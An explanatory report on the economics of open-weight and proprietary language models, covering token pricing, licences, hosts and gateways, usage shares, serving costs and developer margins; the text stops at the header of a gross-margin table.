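# Open-weight and proprietary language models: what they cost, what they return, and what wide adoption of open models would take

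## What does a company choose between?

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Companies use them to answer customers, write software and work through documents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models but do not release the files. These models are called proprietary, or often "closed". Other developers publish open-weight models, whose files anyone may download and run. Most of the leading developers in this group are Chinese.

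The weights are the numbers that a developer's computers adjust during training until the model's output is good. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, describes a model as consisting of the architecture (the plan of the calculation), the parameters (which include the weights), and the code that runs it. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without the developer's help.

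Larger models need more powerful computers. Open-weight models range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters (Gillin, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is at the top of that range. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each piece of text through only a few parts of the model. That reduces the calculation required, but the computer still needs enough memory for the whole model because any part may be needed next.

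### How the bill adds up

Models read and write in tokens, each often a word or part of one, and sellers usually quote prices per million tokens. The customer's own program sends text to the model and receives the answer through an API (application programming interface), so nobody has to type into a chat window. OpenAI computes the charge by multiplying the tokens in each category by that category's price and adding the results:

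bill = (input tokens × input price) + (cached tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

Input is everything the customer sends. Output is everything the model writes, including any reasoning before the answer. Output costs more because the model has to write it one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. The hardware can process input tokens in parallel because the whole prompt is there from the start.

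Cached input is text that the model has recently processed. Many requests open with the same instructions, so the seller can store the intermediate results for that opening instead of computing them again. Agents are programs in which a model works through a task in many steps. The saving matters most for them because every turn sends the full session again, as Together AI's *Making open models work for long-horizon agentic workloads* points out.

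Providers can charge separately for storing text in the cache. On OpenAI's price list of autumn 2026, writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reading from it costs a tenth of that price. Using a prompt twice therefore costs 1.35 times the input price with the cache and 2 times without, so caching saves money from the first reuse. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic charges twice the input price to keep text for an hour and a fortieth of the input price for each later read, so caching saves money only from the second reuse.

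Take a firm that receives 100,000 customer emails a month and wants a model to sort them into complaints, refund requests, order questions and so on. Suppose each request carries 1,500 tokens of fixed instructions and a 500-token email, and the model answers with 20 tokens. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, costs $0.10 per million input tokens, $0.01 cached and $0.50 for output. The month then comes to:

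- instructions, read from the cache: 150 million tokens, $1.50
- emails: 50 million tokens, $5.00
- answers: 2 million tokens, $1.00

The total is $7.50, ignoring the small cost of cache writes. Without caching it would be $21. GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in the family, costs 100 times as much in every category, so the same emails would cost $750. A firm that can wait for its answers may pay less. Anthropic, for example, halves the token prices of Mythos 5.1 for work sent in batches.

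### Three arrangements

With **a proprietary API**, the firm sends its emails to the developer, which owns the weights, runs the machines and charges by the token. Sometimes the firm goes through a licensed partner instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for example, offers the model directly and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Either way, the weights stay private and the developer sets the terms. By default, Anthropic keeps what customers send to its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. OpenAI is closing its service for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a customer's own examples), and models that customers have already tuned will be available only as long as their base models are.

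**An open-weight model from a host.** A host is a company that runs models made by others and sells access by the token. The firm still sends its emails to someone else's machines and gets a bill with the same categories, but it can switch hosts and keep the same model. In an interview for Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, Frank Nagle of MIT compares hosts to Red Hat, which built a business on the free operating system Linux: the customer gets the benefits of openness, and the vendor takes on the risks of downtime and security.

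Developers of open-weight models usually sell access too, competing with the hosts. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 at $1.40 per million tokens for input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The month's emails would cost about $118 at those prices, less than a sixth of the Astra bill but nearly 16 times the Luna bill. Open-weight models are cheaper on average, but a small proprietary model can cost less than a large open-weight one.

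**Self-hosting.** The firm downloads the weights and runs them on hardware that it owns or rents. It pays for machines, electricity and the people who keep the system going, and it pays the same in a month with no emails at all. In return it decides where the data go. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, gives this as a main attraction for health care, law and finance, where sending data to an outside API is often not an option. (Falconer works for Confluent, a software vendor.)

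A company does not need a giant model to sort emails. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reviews new models on a blog, considers an excellent size for a reasonably well-equipped laptop. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is much larger. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, and Interconnected's *Kimi’s tightrope* calls the computing resources needed to run it "considerable".

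Some services fall between buying from a host and self-hosting. Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* page advertises dedicated inference alongside ordinary per-token access. With dedicated inference, the host runs the model on hardware reserved for one customer. The customer avoids the engineering work but pays for the reserved capacity even when it is idle.

### Open weights and open source

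People often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative does not. Version 1.0 of its definition starts from four freedoms: anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to supply three things:

- the parameters
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data
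- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The developer does not have to release all its training data, but it must fully describe any data it cannot share, including where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list the training data that are public or that others can buy.

Few commercial models qualify as open source AI. A presentation from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that helps organisations manage open source software, gave OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit research groups, as examples that do. It listed Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as models that do not. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a classic open source licence, but disclosed neither the training data nor the methods specific to the model.

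This makes little difference day to day for the firm with the emails, since the weights are enough to run and fine-tune the model. It matters when somebody asks what the model was trained on. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative grants that open weights have immediate value because they free users from a single vendor, but argues that without data and code they may be unable to fully audit, improve or secure the system.

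### What the licences allow

Open-weight models come with licences that differ in the commercial use they allow. The permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow nearly any use, including resale, as long as the user keeps the licence notice. GLM-5.2 uses the MIT licence, and Qwen 3.8 27B uses Apache 2.0. Drawing on a report by Mozilla, the Open Source Initiative counts five of the ten most used open models in 2026 as having licences it approves.

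Other developers write their own licence conditions, and Willison has collected several. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, with an added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. This condition would not affect a firm that uses the model to sort emails.

Moonshot AI went further a year later in its *Kimi K3 License* (2026). The license covers the weights, code and documentation free of charge, but a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, passes $20 million in any twelve months. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. So the firm with the emails may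 run K3 on its own machines without paying a license fee, while the host it might prefer to buy from has to negotiate with Moonshot first.

The French developer Mistral set a revenue limit for Devstral 2, a coding model it released in December 2025. The licence gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in worldwide monthly revenue, so they can download the model but may not use it or modified versions of it. On the same day, Mistral released the smaller Devstral Small 2 under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has no revenue limit. A buyer therefore has to check the licence of each model, even when the models come from the same developer.

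### Suppliers, hosts and gateways

The main proprietary suppliers in late 2026 are OpenAI with the GPT-6 family, Anthropic with Claude, and Google with Gemini 4. xAI also sells Grok. Open-weight models have more suppliers. The table lists the leading open-weight models and the number of companies selling access to each, including the developer if it sells its own. The data come from the November 2026 version of *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* ("Comparison of Open-Weight Models") by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models.

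| Developer | Country | Model | Parameters, total / active | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 19 |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | 774 billion / 50 billion | 1 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | 552 billion / 16 billion | 27 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 753 billion / 40 billion | 29 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion / 17 billion | 4 |
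| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion / 42 billion | 4 |
| InclusionAI | China | Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 billion / 25 billion | 1 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion / 52 billion | 1 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion / all | 10 |
| Institute of Foundation Models | UAE | K2 Horizon | 375 billion / 23 billion | 1 |
| Reflection | US | Beam 1.0 | 501 billion / 23 billion | 5 |
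| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion / 12 billion | 9 |

Four of these models have only one seller, their developer (last column). A company that wants one of them but has no machines of its own is about as dependent on one supplier as it would be with a proprietary model.

Some developers also offer both kinds of model. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, and Google publishes a family of small ones called Gemma. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max private in May 2026, then decided in July to publish those of Qwen 3.8 Max. Several developers now sell access to a model before they publish its weights, so the model is effectively proprietary until then. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November, it promised to publish the weights after further safety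 work.

Hosts include Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten and DeepInfra, and larger firms such as Databricks. Most get the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of more than 3 million models. Nvidia bought Hugging Face in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion. Hosts compete on price, speed and reliability, and many also fine-tune models for customers.

A gateway gives the customer one account and one interface, and passes each request on to a developer or a host, so it need not run any models itself. OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe bought in August 2026 for a reported $7.5 billion, connects customers to hundreds of proprietary and open-weight models. When the weights of Kimi K3 came out in July, seven companies were offering the model through OpenRouter within the day. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) describes a similar service that carries tens of trillions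 of tokens a month. Gateways suit the many companies that use several models at once. Falconer cites a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which 37% of enterprises had five or more models in production. Gateways also publish figures on their traffic, which are one of the few public sources on what companies actually use.

Eastwood reports that between May and September 2025, a million tokens on OpenRouter cost an average of 23 cents from an open-weight model and $1.86 from a proprietary one. Yet open-weight models received less than nine cents of every dollar spent through Vercel's gateway in July 2026, according to the company's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*.

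## How much are open-weight models used?

Nobody has a complete count of how much open-weight models are used. Gateways publish models' shares of the tokens that pass through them, the corporate spending platform Ramp publishes data on what its customers buy, and investment firms survey executives. Their results differ widely because they measure different things. In August 2026, open-weight models accounted for 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but only 14% of the spending. Among American companies that buy AI, about one in sixteen was paying a service that specialises in running such models.

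### Tokens on OpenRouter

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the largest early study, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that had passed through OpenRouter, focusing on the thirteen months to November 2025. Three of the five researchers worked at OpenRouter and two at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They could not see what people had written, only details such as the model, the time and the number of tokens. They counted a model as open if its weights were public, and added input and output tokens together.

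Over the year, proprietary models from outside China averaged 70% of weekly tokens, open models from China 13.0%, and open models from other countries 13.7%. The share of Chinese open models rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. By the end of the period, open models together had about a third of tokens. Their share jumped when strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 came out, and it stayed up afterwards. Aubakirova and colleagues took this as a sign of real production use rather than brief trials, and concluded that the market had reached an equilibrium with open models at roughly 30%.

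The figure for 2025 depends on the method. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, also using OpenRouter data, put the proprietary share at about 80% for May to September of that year.

The equilibrium did not last. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, estimated OpenRouter's traffic in three separate weeks. Taboga compared the total number of tokens with the number handled by proprietary models from the American laboratories Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

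| Week beginning | All tokens | Four US laboratories, proprietary models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four laboratories' share of OpenRouter traffic barely moved in a year, then fell by almost two thirds between January and July 2026, even though their own traffic nearly tripled. Over the same six months, the traffic of all other models grew almost sixteenfold, from 2.9 to 44.8 trillion tokens a week, and accounted for five sixths of OpenRouter's growth.

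Most of the remaining 77% is probably open-weight, but it also includes proprietary models from other developers, such as the ones that Alibaba keeps private. In mid-July, the five models with the most weekly tokens on OpenRouter were all open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai.

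No open-weight developer has held the lead for long. According to the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, DeepSeek lost its early lead to MiniMax and Kimi models in late 2025 and early 2026, and new releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek itself then changed the order again.

### Tokens and dollars on Vercel's gateway

Vercel has published an index of its gateway's traffic every month since May 2026, each edition covering the month before. Unlike the OpenRouter figures, it gives open-weight models' share of spending as well as their share of tokens.

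| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The April and June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the July figures come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports the August results and gives the April token share as 13% instead of 11%. Vercel warns that it may revise earlier months, so a difference of a point or two between editions means little.

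The trend is much larger than any such revision. Open-weight models had less than 10% of the gateway's tokens in December 2025 (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026). Their daily share rose from 28.4% on 24 June to a record 62% on 22 August (Constellation Research, *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, 2026). On 19 October, heise online (2026) reported that the share had passed 70% for the first time. That figure is for September if the index kept to its usual schedule.

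Even these numbers were partly out of date by November, because customers had stopped using some of the models they covered. Models on Vercel's gateway now have a half-life of about six weeks, and most of the traffic runs on models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*).

The two columns of the table together give the difference in average price. In August open-weight models had 56% of tokens and 14% of spending, which leaves 44% of tokens and 86% of spending for proprietary models. Relative to the gateway's average price per token:

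- an open-weight token cost 14 / 56 = 0.25 times the average
- a proprietary token cost 86 / 44 = 1.95 times the average

The average proprietary token cost about 7.8 times as much as the average open-weight one (1.95 / 0.25), the same ratio Vaughan-Nichols arrives at. That ratio covers everything customers bought on each side, including hard programming work on Claude and simple chat on small DeepSeek models. A customer who replaced a proprietary model with an open-weight model of similar ability would usually save less.

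The same calculation gives a ratio of almost 10 for June and about 6 for July. The ratio went back up in August, when the gateway's average price per token fell by 23.2%. That fall, combined with the shares in the table, implies that the average open-weight token cost roughly 20% less than in July and the average proprietary token about 5% more. The gateway's average price fell because a much larger share of the traffic went to open-weight models. With July's split, it would have risen slightly.

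Proprietary use on the gateway was still growing in July, the latest month for which Vercel's growth rates are available. Total tokens rose by 59% that month and total spending by 37%. Given the shares in the table, tokens on proprietary models must have grown by more than 40% and spending on them by about 30%, even though their share of both fell. Anthropic alone received 64% of all spending in August and, according to Kitson, at least 61% in every month since December.

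### Why spending rose in July

Between April and June, the open-weight share of tokens nearly tripled while the share of spending hardly changed. This was mostly due to DeepSeek, whose tokens are very cheap and made up 22.6 of the 29 percentage points of open-weight token share in June. In July, its V4 Flash model processed nearly a fifth of all tokens on the gateway at about a sixteenth of the average price, so it accounted for little more than 1% of spending.

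The open-weight share of spending more than doubled in July because customers began to buy more expensive open-weight models in quantity. Vercel attributes over 90% of the increase to Z.ai, which began selling GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot, which launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Their tokens cost more than eleven times as much as DeepSeek's, so a modest amount of traffic was enough to raise the open-weight share of spending.

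Both models are built for agents that work through long tasks, which takes many tokens. A request to K3 was about twelve times as long as one to its predecessor, K2.5. K3's daily traffic tripled between its first week and the last week of July, and Moonshot's share of all spending on the gateway quadrupled to 2.3%. Traffic on older Kimi models fell only slightly, so Moonshot was gaining new work, not just moving existing customers to a more expensive model. GLM-5.2 had grown even faster from a small start, with its daily tokens rising about fiftyfold in the second half of June.

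The four largest proprietary laboratories' combined share of spending fell to 89% in July, after seven months at 93% or higher. Google accounted for most of the decline. Its customers did not necessarily move their spending to Moonshot, since shares don't track who switched to what. Vercel considers GLM-5.2 and K3 the first open-weight models to do a meaningful part of the work that used to go to proprietary laboratories. The dollar figures support this, though a share of 8.6% is still small.

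The rise in open-weight tokens came largely from consumer products, such as personal assistants, where usage shifted from Google to DeepSeek. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to about a quarter. Most of the share that Google lost in July went to DeepSeek. Consumer products use many tokens at a low price per token. In June, they made up 43% of the gateway's tokens but 26% of its spending. A few popular apps changing supplier can therefore shift token share substantially without much change in what the typical company does.

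### How many companies pay for open-weight models?

Ramp's data, which cover the payments its American business customers make to AI suppliers, come closer to representing the typical company. In July 2026, 6.1% of the businesses that bought any AI paid for a model-serving platform, a service that gives access to open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Nolan (2026) reports these figures in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, alongside Ramp's shares for Anthropic (43.5%) and OpenAI (39.7%), both of which were still rising. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth of open-source models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

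Ramp's 6.1% is a share of companies, so a start-up that spends $50 a month counts as much as a bank that spends millions. The figure misses companies that run open-weight models through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, because their bills come from Amazon or Microsoft, and companies that run the models themselves, because they pay for hardware. But some of the platforms Ramp counts also sell access to proprietary models, so a payment does not prove that a company uses an open-weight one. The true share is probably higher than 6.1%, but nothing in Ramp's data suggests that most companies use open-weight models.

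In June, about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running at least one open-weight model in production. Open-weight models accounted for 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway that month, so much of the traffic must have come from a few heavy users or from customers too small to count as enterprises.

Another series from Ramp shows American businesses moving to cheaper tokens, but not necessarily to open-weight models. According to Fortune (2026), the price they paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September, and the share of usage going to frontier models, the most capable ones, fell from about 53% in early August to 45%. Many buyers could have found cheaper tokens at the same supplier, since OpenAI and Google both sell small models at low prices. Kitson describes teams on Vercel's gateway switching to a cheaper model from the same supplier. Nine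 in ten of the teams using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and more of them turned to Claude Opus 5, at roughly half the price per token, than to any other model.

**Surveys** ask companies directly, but the best-known ones come from investors in AI laboratories. Andreessen Horowitz, which surveyed enterprises on how many models they use, has invested in OpenAI and in Mistral, which publishes open weights. Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, surveyed American enterprises in late 2025 and put the open-source share of their model use at 11%, down from 19% a year earlier. Menlo benefits when readers believe that enterprises prefer proprietary models, so its figure deserves some caution, though a low share among large American companies in 2025 fits with Ramp's later data. The survey is also dated, because Menlo's respondents answered more than six months before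 GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 became available.

Revenue also gives an indication of how much open models are used. DeepSeek, whose models processed a quarter of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, took in about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about $10 million a month, according to a report in The Information that Nolan summarises. That was roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. The figure excludes what other companies earn from hosting DeepSeek's models.

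**Downloads** were long the main evidence of demand for open-weight models. Constellation Research points out that they showed developers were interested but left it unclear whether companies would use the models in production. Download counts can't show this, because a host may download a model once and serve thousands of customers from that copy, while an automated test may download the same files every night and produce nothing of value. Counts of published projects are even weaker evidence. The Open Source Initiative cites more than 5 million AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020, but many of them may have no users.

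### What the gateways miss

There are good reasons to doubt Aubakirova and colleagues' claim that OpenRouter is representative of how language models are used. A company that is happy with Claude or GPT can buy it from the developer or through its usual cloud provider, so it has little need for a gateway. Usage through subscriptions to chat assistants and coding agents doesn't go through a gateway either. People who sign up for one are disproportionately those who want to compare models and switch between them, often to save money. On Vercel's gateway, they can switch by changing one line of code.

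Gateway customers have unusual habits. In its first index, Vercel found that high-volume workloads on its gateway used more than 30 different models on average, whereas only 37% of the enterprises in the Andreessen Horowitz survey used five or more. OpenRouter's customers are unusual in other ways. More than half of the usage comes from outside the United States, and creative role-play is one of the most popular activities. They also buy very cheap tokens. Tunguz calculates that in the week of 10 August 2026, the models that carried about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens cost around 50 cents per million on average, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5.

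Gateway figures leave out much proprietary use, which on its own would make them overstate the open-weight share of the whole market, but they also leave out a great deal of open-weight use. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who maintains a public dashboard of such data, reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026) that the host Fireworks AI said in early November that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day through models that customers had customised. That is about 280 trillion a week from one line of business at one host, nearly five times OpenRouter's total traffic in Taboga's July week. Vercel's gateway carries tens of trillions of tokens a month. The most widely quoted evidence on open-weight adoption therefore comes from a small part of the market.

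Nobody can yet combine the hosts' and laboratories' numbers into one reliable total. The hosts choose what to announce and when, usually for marketing. Lambert also suspects that the big cloud companies run a large amount of open-weight inference, but has not seen any of them report it separately. Lambert calls all the available measures "incredibly imprecise".

Public data includes almost no self-hosted use. When a company runs a model on its own machines, its requests don't go through a gateway or a host that bills by the token, and the model's developer sees only the original download. Thomson Reuters, for example, has built a model from Alibaba's Qwen for document-review tasks that it used to give to Claude. If it runs this model on its own hardware, Anthropic will process fewer tokens, but no public index will count the tokens the new model processes instead. Use of small models on laptops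 and phones is just as hard to count.

Estimates of open-weight use also depend on the counting rules. In its July index, Vercel counted as open-weight only the traffic of four developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Vercel calls this method conservative because it leaves out Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's open-weight models. But the method can also overcount, because Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 before publishing its weights, and Vercel treats those early tokens as open-weight. Databricks, whose index draws on thousands of enterprises, classifies use by model, so it counts Qwen and Gemma tokens as open-weight. However, its comparison of open-weight and proprietary use covers only models that Databricks hosts.

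Vercel calculates spending shares by valuing every request at the developer's list price, which leaves out negotiated discounts. If large customers get bigger discounts from proprietary laboratories than from open-weight ones, the real gap in spending is smaller than the index shows.

Token counts are a poor measure of work. Agents resend the session at every step, so a long task can add millions of input tokens without producing much text. Models also differ in how much they write. Taboga notes that Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on one standard set of tests, while the median model produced 63 million. A customer who moves a job from a typical model to K3 may therefore double the job's output tokens, and the open-weight share of tokens would then rise by more than the share of work that moved.

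## Why do open-weight tokens cost less?

In August 2026, the average proprietary token on Vercel's gateway cost nearly eight times as much as the average open-weight one. Part of that gap comes from the cost of running the machines, and part from sellers' markup.

### The cost of running the machine

A server costs about the same per hour whether it is busy or idle. What a token costs therefore depends on how many tokens the server produces in that hour:

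cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the server ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

A server's hourly cost is its rent or, for a company that owns the server, the purchase price spread over its working life plus electricity, cooling and upkeep. Utilisation is the fraction of the server's possible output that customers use. Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and can produce 10,000 tokens a second, or 36 million an hour. At full utilisation, a million tokens cost $20 / 36 = $0.56. At 10% utilisation, $20 pays for 3.6 million tokens, and the cost rises to $5.56 per million.

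That tenfold difference is larger than the average price gap between open-weight and proprietary models. Hosts and laboratories serve many customers whose busy hours differ, so they can keep their servers busier than most single companies can. A laboratory can also give idle servers other work. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek uses all its inference servers for customers during the day and moves some to research and training at night, when demand drops.

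The other way to lower the cost is to get more tokens per second from the same server, mainly by batching. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic that follows. If the chip reads the weights once and uses them for a hundred customers' next tokens, the cost of the reading is split a hundred ways. The drawback is that each customer gets text more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts numbers on this trade-off. The chip research firm replayed real coding-agent sessions on Nvidia's GB300 system with a DeepSeek model of 1.6 trillion parameters:

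| Tokens per second for each user | Sessions at once | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | about 415 | $0.008 |
| 168 | about 80 | $0.029 |
| 234 | about 2 | $0.11 |

Making the text appear 2.3 times as fast raised the cost about fourteenfold. These costs are too low to compare with actual prices because they count every token, including the cached ones that make up most of an agent's session, and assume a giant cloud company that owns its chips and pays $2.31 per chip-hour.

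Caching also reduces the server's work, most of all in programming. According to *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, cached input makes up most of what coding customers pay for.

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, so the chip has less to read and fewer chips can hold the model. The 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 fit into 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits each. At 16 bits, a common format for training, they would take 5.6 terabytes. Rounding the weights can make a model slightly worse, so the quality of the same model may differ slightly between hosts.

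The mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic needed for each token. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so it needs roughly an eighteenth of the calculation of a model that used them all. But different tokens go to different experts, so in a small batch each expert handles only a token or two, and the chip reads a lot of weights for very little output. DeepSeek spreads the experts over many machines so that it can combine far more users into one batch. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that the company also overlaps computation with data transfer between machines to hide the delay. These methods lower the cost per token only for a service with heavy traffic.

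Proprietary laboratories can use all these techniques too, and OpenAI and Anthropic already discount cached input. But they do not publish the size of their models, so outsiders can estimate the serving cost of an open-weight model much more precisely than that of Claude or GPT.

### One day at DeepSeek

DeepSeek published the fullest set of serving costs from any major laboratory, covering 24 hours from 27 to 28 February 2025. An average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, ran V3 and R1. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, they cost $87,072 for the day. They processed 608 billion input tokens, of which 56.3% came from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens.

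A server processing prompts handled about 73,700 tokens a second, and one generating answers produced about 14,800. At $16 an hour for eight chips, the formula gives about $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. Handling the day's traffic at these speeds takes about 227 servers, which matches the number DeepSeek reported, so the speeds must be averages over the whole day, with cached input included.

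DeepSeek was then charging, per million R1 tokens, $0.55 for input, $0.14 for cached input, and $2.19 for output, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. If it had sold every token at those prices, it would have taken in $562,027, or 545% more than the servers cost. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, would have been about 85%.

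DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than that because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got discounts at night, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. The costs also leave out training, research and salaries. DeepSeek compiled the numbers itself, but SemiAnalysis reported much lower costs on newer chips, which makes DeepSeek's numbers easier to believe. The cost figures are more useful than the revenue figures because they show that a leading reasoning model could write a million tokens for about 30 cents when OpenAI's list price for a comparable model was $60.

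### Competition among hosts

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Cheryl Wu of GovAI, both research organisations, followed one such case in *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* The details here come from a Chinese-language summary of their study, 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* ("Do China's six AI dragons together earn only 10% of OpenAI plus Anthropic?").

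On 26 August 2026 Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and published the weights at the same time. Other hosts were selling the model within hours, twelve of them a day later and 26 by 15 September. Eight of the 26 charged less than Z.ai. In those twenty days Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Its daily volume dropped by 70%, while total use of the model grew by 17%.

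Ho and Wu found that developers lose much of the traffic on their own models when they charge more than the cheapest host. They estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. A developer that raised the price of an open-weight model would therefore mostly send its customers to other hosts. Anthropic doesn't have this problem with Claude because its cloud partners sell the model under licence.

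Hosts can charge so little partly because they usually pay the developer nothing. The research firm Rhodium made this point in September 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) ("Moonshot and Zhipu earn less, so why do they sell for more than OpenAI?"). The bank Goldman Sachs had suggested in July that Chinese laboratories might start charging cloud companies to host their weights, according to Dina (2026), in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*.

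Some developers of open-weight models now seek a share of the revenue that hosts earn from them. Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. Z.ai is to receive a share of what Amazon earns from GLM-5.3, though neither company has disclosed how much. A host that charged 70 cents and now gives up 30% of its revenue would have to charge $1.00 to keep the same amount, an increase of 43%. That increase would be hard on a host with thin margins, but it would close only a small part of an eightfold price gap.

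### Training bills and margins

A company that hosts an open-weight model doesn't have to pay for the research that produced it, but still has to pay for the machines that run inference. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* distinguishes research spending, which stays the same however much a company sells, from the cost of inference, which grows with every sale.

How much training adds to the cost of a token depends on how many tokens the laboratory sells. If it spends $100 million on a model and sells 100 trillion tokens, it has to recover $1 per million tokens. If it sells ten times as many, it has to recover only ten cents. Taboga cites estimates of the computing cost of several older training runs: $79 million for GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $5.9 million for its base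 model and R1's reinforcement learning together, excluding earlier research. At its February 2025 traffic, DeepSeek could have recovered that in a year by adding two cents to the price of a million tokens. Taboga warns that later analyses cast doubt on DeepSeek's figures, but even a cost ten times as high would add only 20 cents per million tokens.

The large American laboratories have far more to recover. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's earlier *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on computing in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But Anthropic can spread its costs over much higher sales. Ho and Wu, cited by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate annual revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI,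 compared with about $11 billion for six leading Chinese companies combined.

What is known about gross margins does not divide neatly between the two kinds of laboratory:

| Company | Gross margin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
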